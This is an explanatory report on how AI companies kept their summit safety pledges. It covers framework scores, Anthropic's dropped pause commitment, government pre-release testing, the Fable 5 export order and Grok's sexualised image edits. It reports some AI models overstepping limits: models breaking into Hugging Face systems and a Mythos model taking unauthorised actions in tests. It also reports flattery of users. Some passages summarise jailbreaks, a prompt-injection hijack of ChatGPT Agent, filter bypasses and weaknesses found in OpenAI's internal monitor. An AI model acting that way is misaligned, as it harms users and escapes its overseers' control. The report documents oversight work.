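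Three of the six companies without a framework, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, are Chinese, and Chinese rules require public chatbots to undergo security assessments before launch. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed separate domestic commitments in December 2024, promising to assess safety before release and test models throughout their lives, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). But the paper also notes that Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. The domestic rules and commitments therefore do not replace what the three companies promised in Seoul.

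The summit led to at most nine frameworks, and some of the nine companies might have written one anyway, since their rivals had and lawmakers were beginning to take an interest. But the timing suggests that the summit had an effect. All nine appeared in the ten months after Seoul, before California passed its law requiring frameworks and before the EU finished its code of practice, which also calls for them. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, have not published frameworks. That comparison is weak evidence, because companies that were willing to sign were probably more willing to publish in the first place. Still, a shared deadline is the simplest explanation for nine similar documents in ten months.

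### What the frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve companies' frameworks. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, under four equally weighted headings: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They gave each company a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with reasons and quotations from its framework. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

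The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Almost none described a way to discover dangers not already on their lists.

These scores are low, but the benchmark, which SaferAI staff helped to write, goes well beyond the Seoul text. No signatory promised a chief risk officer or an internal audit, yet both count towards the score, so a company could keep every Seoul commitment and still do badly. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, which came third. They graded what each company wrote, so a threshold set far too high to catch anything could still earn points.

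Their comparison with the best existing practices is harder to dismiss. A company that matched the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median. On governance, it would get 75%, against a median of 20%. The median score for naming an executive responsible for risk was zero, although doing so needs no scientific breakthrough.

A better test of whether companies kept their word is whether each framework contains what commitments II and IV describe. METR's December 2025 comparison lists which frameworks had capability thresholds, conditions for halting a release, and conditions for halting development. The table shows these findings beside the overall scores from Stelling and colleagues.

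| Company | Thresholds | Would halt release | Would halt development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
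| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Six companies had all three elements, which is half of those that published a framework and fewer than a third of those that signed. Three of the six (G42, Meta and Microsoft) had no framework before Seoul, so by this stricter test the summit led to at most three complete frameworks. Cohere met the deadline with a document that had none of the three elements. METR explains that Cohere and Nvidia wrote about risks in particular uses of AI instead of catastrophic ones, which may be sensible for their businesses but isn't what they agreed to do.

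The Future of Life Institute's index is broader but less precise. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence under 37 indicators on nine companies, seven of which signed in Seoul. Seven outside experts then used the evidence to give the companies letter grades in six areas. Only one area is safety frameworks, and the others cover topics including benchmark results, military work, whistleblower policies and plans for AI more capable than people.

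| Company | Signed in Seoul | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |

Z.ai got a better mark than Mistral for its safety framework, even though it doesn't have one. The Future of Life Institute says Z.ai's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. Each expert decided how much each indicator counted, so two of them could grade the same evidence differently. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because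 the businesses using those models add their own protections.

The index and the SaferAI study agree that Anthropic and OpenAI have the best frameworks, but the two findings are not independent because SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for that part of the index. The experts did their own grading, however.

The index adds some information about what companies do in practice. The institute sent each company 35 questions about matters that are rarely public, such as who tests its models before release and how it controls the models it uses internally. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but the other four companies did not. The institute could not verify the answers and had to assume they were true, so the grades depend partly on how well companies describe themselves.

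Even so, the experts found problems in what companies had disclosed. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group. It was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of top executives. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, although commitment IV requires one.

### Whether companies do what they wrote

Nobody has measured whether the twenty signatories follow their frameworks. The closest evidence is a study by Wang and colleagues that scored sixteen companies on their 2023 pledges to the White House. Companies that signed both sets of commitments repeated those pledges in Seoul, because the "current best practices" in the Seoul text match the eight White House pledges one for one, from attacking their own models to find flaws to working on the world's greatest challenges.

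Wang and colleagues split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. On average, companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Ten of the sixteen companies have also signed the Seoul commitments, and those ten averaged 63%.

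Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average score of 17% and eleven companies scoring zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the average could not exceed 20.8% if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the American government. Companies did much better on describing what their models can do, which also helps them advertise the models.

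These numbers may understate what the companies did, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence. A company that guards its weights well but keeps quiet about it, which can be good security, gets the same score as one that does nothing. Apart from one pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised the White House that they would publish evidence.

The objection is fair, but it only partly excuses the companies. At least one company had documented each of the three security indicators, so the others could have disclosed more. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. The true rate of compliance could therefore be above or below 53%.

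The objection is also weaker for Seoul, where companies did promise to publish how they were carrying out their commitments. Wang and colleagues had similarly suggested that companies report on their progress, perhaps six months after signing. They also wanted pledges to specify the goal and the evidence that would prove a company had met it. The promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit came close to that standard, but most of the eight commitments did not.

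The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results. Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it issued in August. This does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but it shows that a threshold does little to constrain a company that can delete it.

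Anthropic provides the best example of a framework changing a product. In Anthropic (2026), the company describes how its framework's rules on chemical and biological weapons led it to build input and output filters. It turned these on for the relevant models in May 2025, so someone who asks Claude how to make a nerve agent now runs into them. This is the company's own account, and its policy predates the summit.

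In 2026 Anthropic also restricted a model called Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. In June it publicly released a successor with added safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute. Commitment IV was meant to produce this sort of restraint. But by then Anthropic's list of thresholds didn't include cyberattacks, so the company seems to have held the model back on its own judgement.

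### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

A pause commitment is the hardest part of a framework to keep, because the company may have to hold back a finished model or stop training while its rivals carry on. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pause commitments, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

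Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of protections. Under the policy, the company would pause development and release if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety measures.

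Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how they changed across earlier versions of the policy. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, set a much lower bar. It let Anthropic reduce its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic made this change in a footnote, five months after signing in Seoul, and many people went on believing that the pause was unconditional.

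On 24 February 2026, five days after governments met in New Delhi, Anthropic published version 3.0 and dropped the pause commitment. The new policy has one list of what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list keeps the protections already in place, but several harder measures moved to the second, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its model weights.

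Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and a risk report every three to six months. It must explain in each report why it considers the remaining risks worth taking. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and a separate trust must approve the report.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change, including the limits of its tests. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that stronger models had arrived before the results did. The company had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would be a clear warning that governments and competitors would act on. Instead, there was a long argument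 about whether the model had reached the threshold.

Competition and politics mattered at least as much. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It had expected governments to act by then, but they mostly hadn't. Some of the protections it had planned for later models were beyond any single company. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

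Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, add a reason from the policy itself. Under the old system, declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered expensive protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to do so.

Their first reaction to the new policy was negative. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without a pause commitment. They also thought a pause would have been a more believable warning to the world than a report on a website, because it would have required a sacrifice from the company. They feared that other companies would drop their own pause commitments without publishing similar reports. And they argued that if no company can stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

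They were still mildly in favour. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. The experts behind the AI Safety Index disagreed. They described the industry's changes as moving goalposts, and the index recommends that Anthropic reverse its own changes.

Both sides have a point, but the change affected Anthropic's default level of protection as well as its candour. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong protections and could lower them if rivals lagged behind. Under the new one, it starts with weaker protections and strengthens them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. Most of the time nobody is sure what competitors are doing, and in those conditions the new policy favours carrying on, whereas the old one favoured caution.

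### Whether the Seoul text allowed the change

In Seoul, Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, and it made no exception for competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, states that the company "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry "unilaterally". The two statements look incompatible.

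Anthropic nevertheless has a reasonable defence in the clause on evolving approaches. The clause covers all eight commitments, including the one about stopping, and Anthropic did what the clause requires by announcing the change and explaining it at length. Companies may also define thresholds using any "relevant risk factors". A company could probably define one by how much danger its model adds to what rivals have already released, in which case it would hardly ever have to stop.

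One weakness in this defence is that signatories left themselves room to adapt "given the evolving state of the science", and only Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous tests concerns science. Its arguments about rivals and politics describe conditions that were well known in May 2024, and having competitors sign the same commitments was meant to solve that problem. Anthropic therefore followed the procedure in the Seoul text but gave up the most important thing it had promised there.

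Other companies have done worse on procedure. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker between versions without a clear justification. The evolution clause's only condition is that companies publish their reasons for changes, so an unexplained weakening breaks the Seoul commitments on any reading.

### Training delays in 2026

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 and wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*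 (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from building more capable models to alignment and other safety projects.

The November delay followed other interruptions that year. OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an internal test. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which a Mythos model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes both pauses. Amodei said that the November delay, unlike those pauses, was not a response to an accident.

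This is real evidence that a company can pause without having committed to do so. Six weeks is a meaningful delay when, by Amodei's estimate, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also under no obligation to pause. Under its current policy, it promises a delay only if it is clearly ahead of all its competitors with a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Otherwise, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

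The delay is weaker evidence that voluntary commitments work, since Anthropic was not carrying out a commitment. It chose when to stop and for how long. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if safety progress by January was not good enough, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and the company will also judge that progress itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, had made the same complaint to Nolan about the summer pauses, saying he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

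Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that all three attached a similar condition, that companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first or said what would trigger a pause or who would decide that it was over.

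Nothing changed in November for people who use Claude. The delay applies to a model that does not exist yet, and the versions already on sale remained available.

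## Has government testing changed what companies release?

The governments at Bletchley Park wanted someone besides the developer to examine a model before the public could use it, and Britain and the United States have since set up institutes that do this. Their testers have found flaws in safeguards that companies then fixed, sometimes before launch. But the institutes cannot stop a release, and Anthropic will decide for itself when to end its November delay. When the American government forced a model off the market in June 2026, it used export controls, which did not come from the summits.

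### What the Bletchley participants agreed

In the Bletchley testing agreement, no company promised to let governments test its models before release, although people often describe the agreement that way. According to the chair's statement published by the UK government, the ten companies and the political leaders "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release, and that developers have a responsibility to carry out tests. They set no minimum time for a test and didn't settle what would happen if a model did badly.

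Governments went a little further. They recognised an "increasing role" for themselves in making sure outsiders test models developed in their countries, and agreed that these tests should happen both before and after deployment. Beyond that, they stated only intentions: they "plan" to invest in public testing, depending on their circumstances, and "will plan" to share results where they safely can and to work towards common standards "in due course". In its press release, the UK government presented all this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging their own models.

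By the end of the session, Britain had already launched its AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024.

### Two institutes without legal powers

Britain built its institute out of a taskforce it had set up earlier in 2023. It gave the institute no legal right to see a model or block its release, so the first dispute was over access. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the institute test a model before release. The Financial Times reported that companies had complaints too, and wanted to know which tests the institute would run, how long they would take and what would happen after a bad result. Nobody had answered these reasonable questions at Bletchley.

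The American institute also relies on voluntary agreements. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the institute's parent agency. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

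Access to AI models is much better in 2026 than it was in the spring of 2024, at least for the American institute. Anthropic has since promised the American government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. Anthropic and the other companies can withdraw what they have offered.

Both institutes have narrowed their work since Bletchley. British ministers renamed theirs in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the Trump administration first renamed the American one that June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mission is to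 concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

The American institute is also weak as an organisation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The Commerce Department hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute now reports informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will bias its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it money and influence.

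### How a test works

A test starts when the developer hands over a model, often with its safeguards weakened or removed, as NIST explains. Testers need that version because a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and someone may later find a way past the refusal. They also test the model with its safeguards on to see how hard they are to bypass. Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and the American agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

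The British and American government institutes ran their first joint test in autumn 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the safeguards. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers something it should refuse, and they worked in most cases. The institutes pointed out that other companies' models had the same weakness. Anthropic released the model in October, about four weeks before the institutes published their results.

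Developers have largely decided how long testers get. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order meant to make the arrangement more regular. It sets up a voluntary review period before release, which the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) puts at 30 days. The National Security Agency will also run classified benchmarks under the order, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

The institute tells the developer what its tests found, the developer decides what to fix, and any public report comes last, if at all. The American institute suddenly stopped making its reports public in 2026, and Congress began asking why in August. That same month, the White House finished the testing framework that the June order called for, but it did not disclose the document or the measures that testers would use (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under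 wraps*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore depend on companies to learn what a test changed, and companies have an incentive to describe the cases that ended well.

### Flaws that companies repaired

The best-described repairs date from 2025. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its filters against biological and chemical weapons. Government testers found they could get past the filters by putting a harmful conversation into code. Anthropic said it had restructured the filters to deal with the whole class of attack instead of patching one example.

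OpenAI gave a similar account of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and acts for the user. American testers found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack, in which hidden text on a web page feeds the agent false instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any site where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The testers had seen the product before launch but attacked the released version, so the fix came after release. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI changed some of its filters and settings as a result.

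These are real changes to products that many people use, and they show that government testers can find flaws the company's own staff missed. But a developer would want to make them anyway once it knew of the flaw, since they cost little and caused no delay. They do not show what a company would do if a test suggested that it should not release the model at all. Anthropic's training pause in summer 2026 does not show this either, because it followed accidents, one of them during a British test, rather than a poor test result.

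### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners working on cyber defence. By then, the American government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

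Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

Both sides treat a jailbreak as the reason for the order, but accounts differ on who found it. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said at the time that the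 government had given it only verbal evidence.

Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the danger the order removed was still freely available from other models. Anthropic was defending its own product, however. It said the American institute had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but the institute has not given its own account publicly.

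The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick had confirmed the decision. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after it disappeared.

Fable came back with a new filter, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. The company says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable now tells users when it has blocked a request and passes the request to an older model. But the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so people who had never tried to misuse Fable got a slightly worse product.

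None of the repairs that followed the institutes' tests was this abrupt, and the government hadn't needed Anthropic's agreement. It also hadn't followed the test results very closely. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists the officials who reportedly shaped the first response to Anthropic's models, and none of them worked at the testing institute, whose director met Anthropic the following Monday. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts, which the public evidence suggests it didn't get.

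### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary delay

Two weeks after the Fable order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. This was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and OpenAI said publicly that the arrangement should not become normal practice.

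The American institute then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the first customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

This is the clearest public case of government testing delaying a release, but it is hard to learn much from it. Altman did not say what had changed, or whether the changes affected the model, its filters or only the launch plan. Whether OpenAI had a choice is also in dispute. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed out that the June executive order rules out compulsory licensing. The order does rule it out, but the government had used export controls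 against a rival's model ten days after Trump signed it, so OpenAI had reason to worry about what refusing a request might lead to.

### Do tests for severe risks protect ordinary users?

Tests of an AI's hacking ability help protect everyone, including people who use chatbots only for recipes and tax questions, who can still lose money if someone else uses AI to attack their bank. ChatGPT Agent is a stronger example of why testing matters to users, because their own accounts were at risk. Security testing will matter more directly to people as they give AI agents access to their email and shopping accounts.

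The argument fails for most of what can go wrong in a conversation. A model can pass every test for biological weapons and still give a frightened patient bad advice, or encourage a teenager who should be talking to a parent. These problems also need different safeguards, because a filter trained to spot requests for nerve agents won't detect harm in a long conversation about loneliness.

At Bletchley, governments wanted tests to cover "societal harms" as well as national security, so the institutes' present focus on national security is a later choice. That choice has some merit, because governments know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies do not, while doctors and teachers can judge a chatbot's everyday advice without a security clearance. But somebody still has to test the everyday advice, and the institutes' work on weapons should not count as a substitute.

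Safeguards against severe risks also burden ordinary users. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it deliberately set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests. Protection against serious attacks may justify these burdens, but most of the people affected had no part in the decision.

### The joint tests

The institutes' joint tests were closer to everyday use. The network that leaders had proposed in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In a trial run, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the general knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1, its performance in several languages and whether it invented facts when summarising a text.

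Singapore led a larger exercise, which the network published in 2025. Testers gave more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They tried to get the models to invade someone's privacy, help with violent or non-violent crime, infringe copyright or comply with a jailbreak. People and an AI model both judged the replies.

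Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the gaps varied with the kind of harm. The AI judge was also less reliable in some languages, which matters because developers rely heavily on AI judges to score large tests. A company that tests only in English, or uses a model to mark Telugu replies without a human check, can easily overestimate how safe its product is for Telugu speakers. In New Delhi, companies later made their own pledge on languages.

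A third exercise, also in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of personal information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The institutes were mainly trying to work out how to test agents, and they warned readers not to judge the models by the results.

No developer seems to have announced a product change because of these exercises, and their design made such a change unlikely. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma were already public when the institutes tested them, and anyone could download the weights, so their makers could not have repaired the copies in use. The joint tests were research on methods. They may improve later tests, but they were not the pre-release checks that governments had discussed at Bletchley. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

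### Who may talk to outside evaluators

Private evaluators also test models, and they depend even more than governments do on a company's goodwill. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned how staff deal with such evaluators.

OpenAI said an internal investigation found that three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not describe the information or what the three had done with it.

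The researchers say working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. Korbak wrote that he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

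EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relays further details from a later Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher on Signal, a messaging app that OpenAI had not approved for work. OpenAI told the Journal that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. A company has good reason to object to staff discussing confidential work in messages that delete themselves. But outsiders cannot tell whether the three leaked anything that mattered, or whether colleagues who had kept to approved channels would have kept their jobs.

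The case matters for testing whichever account is right, because evaluators learn where to look partly from staff who know the system, and those staff now have reason to say less. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had spent three weeks that summer testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI, and METR reported weaknesses in the older version it examined. OpenAI replied that it had patched the weaknesses that affected the version in use. METR said it had not checked this claim.

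## What changed products after users were harmed?

Government testers try to find flaws before anyone gets hurt, but in three cases involving companies that signed a pledge at the Seoul summit, the harm came first. Grok edited photographs to undress strangers, ChatGPT flattered its users and allegedly encouraged a suicidal teenager, and Meta's rules let its chatbots flirt with children. All three companies then changed their products, sometimes within days, in response to complaints, news reports, lawsuits and regulators, and none cited a summit pledge as the reason.

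### Grok and photographs of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Grok has an account on X, where it answers users' requests in public. In December 2025, xAI added image editing to X, so a user could send Grok a photo of a woman they didn't know, ask it to remove her clothes, and have the result posted publicly.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. They used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.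 The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated about three million sexualised images, but it started counting two days earlier, included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

The centre's sample of 20,000 images contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026) describes "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, but the figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and some of the sexualised images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

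Grok lacked a safeguard that its competitors had. Reuters reporters gave it clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused the same or nearly the same prompts. So xAI could have prevented most of these images with methods its rivals already used.

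*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that since the spring Grok had been complying with about 90% of requests to undress someone. X's filter for child abuse images matched pictures against a database of known ones, so it would not automatically catch a picture Grok had just made.

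Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He said that if someone tricked it into doing so, the company would fix the bug at once.

### Why X acted when it did

Complaints from users had achieved little. A post about Grok undressing women got more than 27 million views in June 2025, half a year before the flood. In its first official response to the flood, on 3 January 2026, X blamed the people writing the prompts, threatened to suspend their accounts and announced no change to Grok, as Ars Technica reported in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

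By then governments were involved. France had called the content "clearly illegal" the day before, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond. On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image-making on the network to paying users.

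Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of 10–11 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation that Monday, and California's attorney general announced one on Wednesday. Later that day, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X also promised to block such images elsewhere in Grok on X, but only where they are illegal.

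This sequence suggests that governments were the main cause, although bad publicity came at the same time and nobody can fully separate the two. X had a commercial reason not to make the change. Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. Musk was also boasting about the app's place in the charts.

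The changes were effective on X itself. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), also by AI Forensics, reported that what appears to be the same measure had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. Most of that fall came before X's second announcement, so either charging for the feature had a large effect or X had started making changes before it announced them.

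Grok's separate app and website, however, produced sexualised images for 45 of the Reuters reporters' 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The samples are too small to show whether anything had improved. In 17 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the picture would be used to degrade the person. xAI replied to Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

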